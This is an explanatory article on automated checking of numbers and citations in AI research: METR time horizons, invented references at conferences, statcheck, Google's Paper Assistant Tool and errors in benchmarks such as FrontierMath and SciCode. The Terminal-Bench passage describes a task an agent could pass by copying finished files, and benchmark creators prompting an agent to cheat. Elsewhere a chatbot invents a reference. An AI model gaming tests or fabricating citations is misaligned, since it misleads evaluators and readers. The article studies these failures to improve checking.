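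Anyone who reads METR's time-horizon chart as a steady climb in ability also assumes that equal steps in the time horizon mean equal progress, which METR never promised. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models and letting the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

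How much evidence is enough also depends on the claim. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out, using METR's published data, that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours and that only 14 of METR's tasks at the time fell in that range. A program could do the same count for any chart, but 14 tasks may be enough to show that models improved over six years and still be far too few to rank two models released a month apart.

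METR lists conclusions that the time horizon doesn't support. The time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work alone, and it doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. For computer tasks that depend on vision, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. A list like this helps a checker because a language model can compare a sentence in a new paper with it, rather than having to work out the metric's limits for itself.

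The limits also shift as AI improves. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The same formula and code can therefore support a claim about a model from 2024 but not the same claim about a model from 2026.

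Outsiders can now test some of these claims with little effort. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with code written almost entirely by AI. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or from an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty in various ways changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the time horizons were less stable. Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

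So the data support the estimated doubling time for time horizons much better than they support any one model's time horizon. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the error would grow with difficulty. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out because the public data don't show who did which task, and asks METR to release that information.

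## Can a tool tell whether a cited source supports the number?

In İlter's first check of the reference lists of 50 surveys on language models, 17.0% of the citations seemed to refer to works that don't exist (*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, 2026). Suppose an author repeats that figure today and cites İlter's preprint. The preprint exists, and a search of its text finds "17.0%". But İlter withdraws the figure in the current version, from November 2026, because faults in the checking program had produced most of it. The corrected rate of invented references is 0.14%.

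Checking a citation means finding out whether the source exists, whether it contains the number, and whether it supports the sentence, with each step harder than the last. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, warns that a tool that verifies a citation has usually checked only that the source exists.

### Looking up the reference

To check that a source exists, a program extracts the reference's title, authors and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code that publishers register for a paper). It looks up the identifier and compares the registered title with the one in the reference. If that fails, it searches for the title in databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex.

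Printed titles often contain small slips, so programs accept near matches. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, calculate

similarity = 1 − d / L,

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. "Deep leaning" is one character away from "Deep learning", which has 13, so the similarity is 0.92. Sakai and colleagues accept anything from 0.9 upwards.

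İlter accepts a title similarity of at least 0.85, which on its own would let some wrong papers through. For example, two hypothetical surveys, "A Survey of Safety in Language Agents" and "A Survey of Safety in Language Models", have a similarity of 0.86. İlter therefore also requires every long word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the database record. If the first survey were cited and the database returned the second, the match would fail because "Agents" has no close counterpart.

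Many false alarms arise before the search begins. İlter's first program read references from PDF files, and the conversion to text often dropped the space after a DOI. The program then treated the DOI and the next few words as a single code, couldn't find it and labelled the citation invented. Of the 939 citations it flagged, 652 were sound when İlter read the same reference lists from the papers' LaTeX source. Another 208 matched no reference and were probably bits of tables and broken lines. None of the 939 was an invented reference. Most of the invented references İlter later found were in papers from which the first program had extracted no citations.

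Reading the LaTeX source removed most of these false alarms, but the automatic lookup still performed poorly. It flagged 49 references, of which 5 were invented, and missed 8 other invented references that İlter found by hand. Its precision was 10%, and its recall was at most 38%, since İlter didn't read the 8,645 references that the program had accepted.

The missed references mostly resembled real ones. Nine of the 13 invented references mixed details of a real paper with false details. One gave the correct identifier for a real paper, Self-Refine, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. The identifier therefore leads to a real paper on the right subject. Comparing authors' names helps only if the program has found the real paper, and in İlter's audit this comparison flagged only two of the nine.

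Low precision is normal for this task. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, a manual check confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references. Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference in 295 of the 2,950 papers they flagged.

| Audit | Flagged | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 | 10% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 references | 30 | 6% |
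| İlter, from LaTeX source | 49 references | 5 | 10% |
| İlter, from PDF files | 939 references | 0 | 0% |

The main reason is that invented references are rare. If 14 references in 10,000 are invented, a checker that finds all 14 and wrongly flags just 1% of the rest will raise about 100 false alarms, for a precision of 12%. Using the same method for both years, Sakai and colleagues confirmed invented references in 2% of the papers they had flagged from 2024 and 14% of those from 2025, because invented references had become much more common.

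Maxim Topaz, who led an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*, told 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that false alarms were the team's biggest technical problem. The team checked 97 million references, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 97,000 false alarms. Chris Graf, research integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, likewise told Retraction Watch that simple tools can flag real references because authors format them in many ways and often leave out the DOI.

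Safety papers are likely to cause more false alarms than most, because they cite many forum posts, system cards and evaluators' reports. İlter had to identify 79 similar sources by hand after the automatic rules failed to recognise them. A checker should report such a source as "not checked" instead of "not found", since the database was unlikely to contain it.

### Invented references at AI conferences

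The best-known count comes from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Their tool flagged any reference it couldn't find online, and staff checked those by hand. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which classifies the results, the tool searches the web and academic databases and tests links and DOIs.

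GPTZero published a list of 100 invented references it found in papers it scanned. It reports 51 affected papers in one place and 53 in another, which is about 1% of those scanned. One paper contains 13 of the 100 references. Some are obviously fake, with authors such as "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname". At least three reviewers had read each paper.

Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero had found hundreds of invented references. GPTZero also mentions hundreds, but it has published only 100 confirmed cases, so the larger number is harder to check.

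Part of the dispute was over what counts as a fabricated citation. One listed reference names a real paper but omits two of its authors, adds someone who didn't write it and gives the wrong conference. A colleague of one of the researchers who cited it objected that this was a wrong attribution in a background section, not a fabricated source. GPTZero counts such changes as fabrications because it considers them typical of language models and rare in human writing.

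For another listed paper, the authors said they had made a mistake in generating the reference and supplied the one they had meant. The intended reference has the same first author as the printed one but a different title and identifier. The citation was therefore meant to point to a real source, but a reader could hardly have found it.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report a much higher figure: roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 has at least two references that are probably invented. They count only works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, and ignore errors in the year or venue. Their program searches several databases, then runs a web search for anything it can't find.

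One in twenty would be about 265 of the 5,290 accepted papers, five times as many as GPTZero listed, although GPTZero needed only one invented reference to list a paper. GPTZero's list is a minimum because it includes only cases a person confirmed. The higher figure counts likely cases and may include some false alarms. İlter's experience is a reason for caution, but the added web search should remove many of the mistakes İlter's first program made.

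Sakai and colleagues studied 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. The number of papers with at least one confirmed invented reference rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six meetings, had 154 of these papers, or 3.7% of its total. These figures are minimums because the team looked mainly at references to papers from these conferences and from one preprint server.

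Other fields show a similar rise. In the audit that Topaz described to 林, invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 biomedical papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that four large archives of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

In İlter's surveys, ordinary errors are still more common than invented references. İlter found 41 references to real works with a faulty DOI or other identifier, about three times the number of invented references. In 30 of the 41, the identifier led to a different work. People made such mistakes long before language models, for example by copying a faulty database record. A wrong link can stop a reader from checking a number, just as a nonexistent source does.

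ACL ran an automated check on papers it had already accepted for 2026, and its senior organisers reviewed every flagged reference. ACL says it rejected more than 100 of these papers and regretted doing so because some authors had already made travel plans. It later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process. ICLR announced that it would reject papers that made extensive, undisclosed use of language models, and gave invented references as one result of careless use.

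EMNLP 2026 has the strictest rule of the three. According to GPTZero, whose tool the conference uses, a single reference that the organisers can't verify may lead to a paper's rejection and bar all its authors from EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. The organisers' own check is essential. Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference in only 5% of the papers in which their program had flagged exactly one reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more flagged. GPTZero's tool may be more precise, but the company puts the tool's miss rate at 1 in 100 and acknowledges that its false-alarm rate is higher.

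Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, describes a debate over whether conferences should retract a paper for one false reference or let its authors correct it. The answer probably depends on what the reference was for. An invented source for a passing remark in the introduction does little damage to a theorem, but a number in the main argument has no support if its source was invented.

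Authors can avoid most of this trouble cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about 4 cents each. But the check has to come after the last edit. Topaz began the *Lancet* study after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. Topaz checked all the references, but a journal editor still found one the chatbot had invented.

### Finding the number

Once a program has found the source, it needs the full text. It usually splits the text into passages, ranks them by how closely they match the claim, and looks for the number in the top few. This works well when the number appears in the source in the same form. It fails if the claim uses "0.14%" and the source has "13 of 9,012", unless the program also does the division.

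A paywall can prevent a program from checking a number. If the program can read only the abstract and the number isn't there, it can't tell whether the number appears in the rest of the paper. A poorly designed program will report a mismatch anyway, or a match if it accepts any related abstract.

When a source has been revised, a program that reads the newest version may flag a citation that was accurate when the author wrote it, such as one to METR's time horizons from before their correction. It may also accept a citation of İlter's old figure of 17.0%, which still appears throughout the new version, but only because İlter explains there why it was wrong. If authors cite the version and date, a program can compare the number in that version with the number in the latest one.

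Some numbers appear only in charts. A program that reads text alone will miss them, and one that reads images has to estimate a height between two gridlines, often on a logarithmic scale.

Even when a tool finds the exact number in the cited source, it may be the wrong number, as with the misattributed results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in agent-written papers. A long report contains hundreds of numbers, so a common one such as 20% or 35% will often appear by chance.

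### Judging the sentence

A tool gives a language model the sentence and the retrieved passages, and asks whether the passages support the sentence, contradict it or do neither. The model has to compare the quantity measured, the systems tested, the direction of the result and any qualifications.

Tools still seem to be poor at telling whether a cited source supports a number. Even the system that always fetched the cited papers found only about half of the citation errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted. The closest evidence on numbers is the test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, but it compared numbers with an agent's own files rather than cited papers.

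A dispute over *AI 2027* shows how much judging a citation depends on reading the sentence closely. A critic accused the forecasters of repeatedly misrepresenting the research they cite, and examined in detail a passage saying that self-improvement for general intelligence "had seen minor successes" before 2027. The passage links to a paper on iterated amplification, a proposed way to train AI by breaking hard problems into easier ones and combining the answers.

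The cited paper does report successes, but on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The paper explicitly leaves a convincing demonstration on complex real-world tasks to future work. Looking up the reference would have revealed nothing wrong, and the claim contains no number to search for. Only judging whether the paper supports the claim could have exposed the problem. The right verdict would be "partly supported", because the successes were real but minor, and "general intelligence" goes well beyond what the experiments tested.

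The critic also objected that *AI 2027* treats success in mathematics and coding as evidence that models will learn to judge more subjective work. This objection is weaker as a charge of misrepresentation, because the scenario says that early versions of the method worked on "easily verifiable tasks", which is broadly the limit described in the cited paper. The jump to subjective work is an event the scenario places in 2027, so no earlier source could confirm it and a citation checker has nothing to compare it with. A reader may well find the jump implausible, but that is an objection to the forecast rather than to the citation.

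The critic said two more papers cited in the passage also failed to support it, but didn't explain why. One detailed example isn't enough to show that the misrepresentation happens repeatedly. In reply, a reader agreed that linking to papers that don't support the point is bad practice, but guessed that the forecasters meant a better version of the research would exist by 2027 and had worded this clumsily. The same reader found titotal's criticisms of the forecast's model much more worrying.

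### A 35% fall that became a rise

A citation error may be most misleading when the source, the subject and the number are all right. *Time Horizons Benchmark Numbers Are Understated by ~35%*, a blog post from MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, describes a statistical problem in METR's time horizons and says that fitting the success curves with one fixed slope would raise the published figures by about 35%. It attributes this to an interview with David Rein, a co-author of the original time-horizon paper.

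The 35% figure is in the interview, but it comes from the interviewer, Tim Scarfe, not Rein. In The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, Scarfe says he believes METR published a note according to which a fixed slope would increase the 50% horizons by about 35%. METR's Beth Barnes answers that such differences are small compared with the error bars, and Rein adds that a 30% difference is relatively small. Neither corrects Scarfe on the direction of the change. MindStudio also credits Barnes's remark about the error bars to Rein.

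The note that Scarfe seems to have had in mind gives the opposite direction. METR found that reasonable alternative curves *lower* the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The fixed slope is one of these alternatives, and METR shows its effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in a chart. A reader can also work it out from a table in another part of the note. After a correction for errors in the task lengths, the fixed-slope horizon is 7 hours 51 minutes, and METR states that this correction lowered it by 6%. Before the correction it was therefore

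7.85 hours / 0.94 ≈ 8.35 hours.

METR's standard curve gives 11 hours 59 minutes, so the fixed slope lowers the horizon by about 30%. A reader who believed MindStudio would instead add 35% and get about 16 hours, nearly twice the correct result.

MindStudio's article also gets the cause backwards. It says the penalty in METR's old code had pushed the horizons down, but METR found that the penalty had pushed them up for strong models. Both errors make the published horizons look too low, so a checker that tested only the article's internal consistency would find no conflict between them.

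A search for "35%" would pass the claim, because the number appears in both the interview and METR's note. The note also contains the phrases "fixed slope" and "50% time horizon", and it reports an increase, though in the 80% horizons under the alternative curves. A language model that compared the article with the interview might flag that the claim is attributed to the wrong person, but it would confirm the direction, since Scarfe said that the horizons would increase. To catch the main error, a checker has to follow the citation from the interview to the note and read whether the number describes a rise or a fall.

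## What has happened where automated checks were put into use?

Tests on planted or known errors measure what a checker can find, but someone still has to correct the errors it reports. Journals, conferences and benchmark developers have started using checkers in their ordinary work, and some have published what changed afterwards.

### Statcheck during peer review

Two psychology journals, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, made statcheck, the program that recomputes p-values, part of their peer review. In *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline*, Nuijten (2024) compared them with two similar journals that had not, using more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics from before and after the change. Inconsistent p-values declined considerably more steeply at the journals that used statcheck, as did serious inconsistencies,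 where the recomputed p-value falls on the other side of .05.

The control journals matter because reporting might have improved everywhere. Suppose the share of inconsistent p-values had fallen from 10% to 4% at the statcheck journals and from 10% to 8% at the control journals. If we looked only at the statcheck journals, we would attribute the whole drop of six percentage points to statcheck, but two of those points probably have some other cause, such as better statistical software.

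Even with controls, the study can't fully separate statcheck's effect from other differences between the journals, because they were not randomly assigned to use it. Editors who adopt statcheck probably care especially about statistical reporting and may have introduced other reforms around the same time. With only two journals in each group, one such reform could account for much of the difference. The count also includes only results in a format the program can extract, so an author who rewrites a flagged result in another format lowers the count without correcting anything. Nuijten, who led statcheck's development, calls the result preliminary support for using the program.

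The evidence for statcheck is still encouraging, given that the program needs only seconds per paper, according to LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018). The post compares it to a spellchecker that keeps flagging the post author's first name. Most of statcheck's flags are also quick to resolve, since authors can check their data to see which printed number is wrong.

### Google's feedback before the deadline

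Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) uses Gemini models to send authors a list of suspected mistakes before they submit a paper. Its first trial, in November 2025, was for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The reports did not go to the programme committee, as Woodruff had promised in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, so authors risked little by asking for one.

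Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that authors had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the time the trial ended.

Some of the errors were serious. One author described a simple bug that the team had missed for months and that made their proof entirely wrong. They repaired the proof, but had to change and add seven or eight pages. Vijay Vazirani, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, said that PAT had found a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm, which he fixed in time.

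Google surveyed the authors after this trial and a larger one in January 2026 for ICML, a machine learning conference. These are some of the results that appear in the paper by Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*:

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
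| Feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found substantive theory gaps | 11.6% | 35.4% |

At STOC, nearly all respondents wanted to use PAT again, but more than two in five did not rate its feedback as mostly factual. False claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints. These answers are compatible because an expert can dismiss several false alarms in an hour, and may still find that hour worthwhile if one remaining comment helps fix an error in the main theorem.

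The survey can't measure how many errors PAT missed, because authors don't know about those errors. It may also overrepresent authors whom PAT helped, if they were more willing to reply. In the first report on STOC, which counted only authors who agreed to publication, 97% found the feedback helpful. The figure in later announcements is 94%.

The 11.6% figure, about 14 of the 124 replies, is more informative than the ratings because it refers to gaps that took the authors more than an hour to fix. Jayaram and colleagues point out that STOC reviewers rarely check a proof in full, so many of these gaps would probably have survived peer review.

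Two ICML survey results changed meaning between documents. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, give 35.4% as a share of authors whose papers contained theory. The later paper drops that restriction and reports significant errors in more than one in three respondents' papers. It also drops the restriction on the 31% figure for authors who ran new experiments, which originally covered only papers with experimental results.

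The two documents also give different figures for the share of ICML authors who found the feedback "very" or "mostly" helpful. The retrospective reports 73.3% of 869 replies, and the paper reports 90.7% of 733. If everyone answered the question, that is 637 and 665 people. Removing 136 replies can't raise the number of satisfied authors, so the two percentages can't both describe the same answers. Perhaps the higher one includes a weaker category such as "somewhat helpful", or many people skipped the question. A program that compared the two documents could have flagged the discrepancy, but the explanation would have to come from Google.

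PAT checked about 4,500 papers for ICML at no charge to authors, and the average report took around 30 minutes. The tool divided each paper into sections by theme and gave harder sections more computing time. A final agent merged the reports and searched the web to check for theorems or papers that didn't exist. A survey received 869 replies, covering at most 19% of the papers, so it doesn't show what happened to most of them.

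Trials at two more machine learning conferences followed. Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues write in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* that Google added better search tools for NeurIPS 2026 to reduce invented facts. They describe the aim as a "high-precision filter", which is ambitious given that about a third of ICML respondents had not found the feedback mostly factual. In September 2026, PAT became available to authors submitting to ICLR 2027. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues write in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 54.4% of NeurIPS respondents reported "an improvement in performance". They don't explain whether the tool or the papers had improved, or compared with what. They warn that PAT may flag correct statements and miss real flaws.

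Two rules at NeurIPS and ICLR limit what anyone can learn from these trials. Each paper gets one run, so an author can't use PAT to check whether a repaired proof is now correct. Google also planned to delete every paper and report within seven days of the program's end. This protects unpublished work, but it means nobody can later count the false alarms in a sample of reports unless authors kept theirs and agree to share them.

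Jayaram and colleagues separately tested PAT's recall on 29 known errors from the SPOT collection, and it found 26. That version ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the STOC and ICML authors received reports from the older Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so the result is not an estimate of how many errors PAT found at either conference.

### Does feedback change papers?

A survey of users has no control group, so it can't show how many papers the authors would have improved anyway. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes a much stronger design, in which researchers randomly divided 31,020 preprints from the first half of 2024 into two groups within each of 150 fields. They emailed authors in one group a link to AI feedback on their paper and sent nothing to authors in the other.

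*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that the feedback raised the share of papers revised within a month by 12.55% relative to the control group's share. For example, if 8% of the control papers had been revised, the figure for the other group would be about 9%. The effect was larger for authors with less access to established networks of colleagues who give feedback.

A revision may fix a false theorem, but it may also just add a reference or rewrite the introduction. The control group received no email, so the experiment also can't distinguish the effect of the feedback from the effect of being reminded of the paper. A future trial could email both groups, include the feedback for only one, and have experts who don't know which group each paper was in count the corrected errors.

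Conferences have also started to use AI during review itself. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that all 22,977 papers in full review for the main track of AAAI-26, another AI conference, received a review labelled as AI-generated in under 24 hours. In NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment*, consenting reviewers use a language model with varying amounts of guidance, and senior reviewers assess the results without knowing how much guidance was given. This should give better evidence of review quality than a satisfaction survey, although a reviewer can write a good review and still miss a wrong equation.

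### Wrong answers in benchmarks

A benchmark's answer key is a long list of quantitative claims. Wrong answers in the key lower models' scores, as unprovable formal statements do. This is a particular problem for safety evaluations, which often use low scores as evidence that a model can't yet do something dangerous.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample found that about 1 in 20 still needed correction. When Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be safe. After subtracting that 10%, it concluded that 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

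In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. It held back the new scores until people had checked the problems. A month later, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The review had therefore found errors in 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

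If the sample in the earlier second reviews was typical, those reviewers, who were experts looking for mistakes, had noticed only about one faulty problem in eight. Outsiders could have done little to help, because Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems, to keep the rest out of training data.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. On the corrected version, all scores rose but the ranking of models stayed similar. Epoch AI had earlier concluded that 20% of problems were out of reach by subtracting a 10% allowance for errors from the roughly 30% that models seemed unable to solve. An allowance of 42% would have left nothing. The published totals don't include flags that the human reviewers rejected, so the precision of the AI-assisted review remains unknown.

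Experts, not an AI checker, carried out the best-documented audit of this kind. It covered SciCode, which tests whether language models can write programs for research problems in physics, mathematics and other sciences. The UK AI Security Institute includes SciCode in a public suite of evaluations. In *SCICODE-VERIFIED* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), one expert audited each of the 65 test problems and a second rechecked every approved fix. The experts corrected 262 defects and removed one problem because its description didn't determine a unique answer.

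Of the 262 defects, 192 could cause the benchmark to reject a correct program. One test required agreement to 15 decimal digits, which is more precise than ordinary computer arithmetic can achieve. One reference solution had −2 where the formula required +2. In another problem, the formula for entropy used base-2 logarithms but the text next to it specified natural ones, so a reader couldn't tell whether the answer should be in bits or nats. A unit checker could in principle have caught the entropy mismatch, but Hu and colleagues judged that 78% of the defects that penalised correct programs required specialist knowledge to recognise.

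Programs were still useful for routine checks in this audit. They ran each reference solution against its own tests, and before each release they checked that every change in the files had a recorded reason. The second check kept the corrections from introducing unexplained changes, though a program could not determine whether the reasons were good.

The corrections greatly raised the scores of the 12 models tested. Accuracy on subproblems rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. Accuracy on whole problems rose even more, from 9–27% to 69–92%, because a model gets credit for a problem only if it passes every subproblem, and with one bad test it lost credit for the whole problem.

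Correcting the tests produced only part of this gain. When Hu and colleagues regraded GPT-5.5's old programs with the corrected tests, the number of subproblems passed rose from 160 to 200 out of 287. When GPT-5.5 also received the corrected problem descriptions and tried again, it passed 273. The corrected tests alone therefore account for 40 of the 113 extra passes, or 35%. For the three other models in the same comparison, the share was 20–27%. The rest of the gain came from clearer descriptions and new attempts.

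This leaves some doubt about how hard the corrected benchmark is. Hu and colleagues say they added only what a well-posed problem needs, such as which of two valid sign conventions to use. But such a clarification can act as a hint, and every reviewer was also an author. An outside expert could settle much of this doubt by reading the published log, which gives a reason for each change.

Benchmark errors can also make models look better than they are. In the LessWrong post *Every benchmark is broken*, the author asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer. The benchmark's creators had given each task an average of three hours of human review and had also told an agent to try to cheat. Claude still gave 15 tasks a poor rating. The author checked them by hand, confirmed ten, found that two were false alarms, and lacked the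 expertise to judge the other three.

In one of the ten tasks, an agent must recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version. The finished files were already in a folder the agent could see, and the tests didn't check whether any merge had happened, so an agent could pass by copying those files. The post's author discloses a fellowship at Fulcrum, a group that builds software for such audits, but anyone can confirm the flaw by looking at the task.

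### RoastMyPost

Forum posts have no programme committee or answer key. RoastMyPost, released in December 2025, is a free tool for checking blog posts, with special support for links to LessWrong and the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Authors can run it on a draft and see comments in the margin. It has separate evaluators, which differ greatly in how they reach a verdict:

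| Evaluator | Method | Limits stated by the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Math Check | Tries a calculator program, then a language model | Mainly simple arithmetic; doesn't always run where it would help |
| Fact Check | Searches the web, then judges the claim | Often wrong for lack of context |
| Link Check | Tests whether a page exists | Doesn't test whether the page is relevant |
| Forecast Check | Compares the author's probability with an AI forecast | Only yes-or-no forecasts with a percentage |
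| Fallacy Check | Looks for listed types of bad reasoning | Overly critical; no web search |

There is also a spelling check and an evaluator that gives a short general review.

The maths check first tries to verify a result with Math.js, a calculator library. If a post contains "12 × 45 = 530", the library returns 540 and the error is certain. If the post contains "capacity doubles every four months, so it grows sixfold in a year", a calculator can't help until the words have been turned into 2³ = 8. When the calculator can't handle a claim, the check falls back on a language model's judgement. The first kind of verdict deserves much more trust than the second, even though both come from the same evaluator.

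Users reported that the tool made some useful corrections but also misunderstood some passages. On one post, it found a typo and a factual error about how language models process text. It also wrongly flagged leaps in the introduction as unsupported, apparently because it checked the introduction without the second half of the post, which contained the support. The tool checks a post one chunk at a time. A final step processes the whole post and removes some comments, but evidently leaves some mistaken ones.

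Another user checked a post about *AI 2027*. The tool treated the scenario's fictional company as if the author believed it was real, and reported that GPT-5 and Grok 4 did not exist. In a post about animals, the tool seems to have introduced a unit mismatch of its own by confusing the number killed with the number alive at one time. That post's author clicked through many of the flags and found almost none that called for an edit. One user who praised the spelling corrections still found it more useful to give Claude the post directly.

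RoastMyPost was released without measured recall or precision, and comments from a few users can't replace those measurements. Its developers say the false alarm rate is significant. They recommend the tool for flagging issues for a person to review, and consider it too unreliable for deciding what to publish or telling readers which posts to trust. They could measure recall and precision separately for each evaluator, and the maths and link checks might do much better than the tool's overall reputation suggests.

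### From a flag to a correction

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 research-level questions by 49 mathematicians. A language model reviewed the submissions and flagged 16 possible mathematical issues, which the organisers raised by email with the people who wrote the questions. This led to 12 revisions, mostly minor, and the removal of three questions.

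After the review, authors corrected four more answers as stronger models attempted the questions. In three cases, GPT-5.5 Pro was right and the author was wrong. In the fourth, both were wrong, but the author found the correct answer after returning to the question. A conflicting answer can thus help reveal an error even when it is also wrong.

Statcheck also gives a recomputed p-value that conflicts with the reported one. PAT went further on one SPOT paper by building a counterexample to a false claim that a single call to the same model had accepted. Findings like these are easy to confirm, which is the advantage Castillo-Ramirez saw in counterexamples. RoastMyPost's fallacy check gives authors only an opinion, and it drew the most complaints. The deployments differ in too many other ways to show that the lack of an easily confirmed finding caused the complaints, but it would explain why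 sending comments to the author before publication isn't enough by itself.

The people who judged the flags also knew the material well. Most PAT users were checking comments on their own proofs. The Leipzig authors had already written out solutions to their questions, and doing so had revealed several mistakes before any review began. By contrast, the Terminal-Bench auditor, who had written none of the tasks, had to leave three of 15 flags undecided. Such cases need an outside expert, and this need was also a bottleneck for the Black Spatula Project.

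## How much should a clean report reassure a reader?

A clean report lists no errors, so unlike a flag, it gives the reader no specific point to investigate, only a reason for more confidence. The reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much more.

Suppose a forum post contains 30 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. The author runs a checker that flags 60% of wrong claims, the recall that Bianchi and colleagues measured on planted errors. It also flags 1% of correct claims. The checker flags nothing in this post.

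A claim can pass without a flag in two ways. It may be right and escape a false alarm, which has probability 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, or it may be wrong and slip through, which has probability 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The chance that an unflagged claim is right is therefore

0.9405 / (0.9405 + 0.02) ≈ 0.979,

and the chance that all 30 are right is 0.979³⁰, or about 0.53.

Suppose a second checker with the same rates also reports nothing. If its mistakes are independent of the first one's, a claim is right and passes both with probability 0.95 × 0.99² ≈ 0.931, and is wrong and passes both with probability 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.008. Each claim is then right with probability 0.9915, and all the claims in the post are right with probability 0.77.

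If the second checker flags exactly the same claims as the first, any claim that passed the first will also pass the second, whether it is right or wrong. The second report then adds no information, and the chance stays at 0.53.

These results depend heavily on how often the author makes mistakes:

| Chance that each claim is wrong | All 30 right, before any check | After one clean report | After a second, independent one |
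|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The false alarm rate matters much less than recall. If the checker flagged 10% of sound claims instead of 1%, one clean report would still raise the probability from 0.21 to 0.50. But if its recall were 40%, perhaps because natural errors are harder to find than planted ones, the probability would rise to only 0.39. Real errors may also cluster, since one wrong definition can make ten claims wrong, so these figures are not reliable estimates for any particular post.

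### Checkers that miss the same errors

Two language models are usually somewhere between independent and identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that both accept the same false claim. If they miss errors at rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

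For the two checkers above, the chance that both miss an error is 0.16 + 0.24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false statements, and found a correlation of about 0.25 between the models' errors. With that correlation, both checkers would miss 22% of the errors in a post instead of 16%, and two clean reports would raise the chance that the whole post is correct to 0.70 instead of 0.77.

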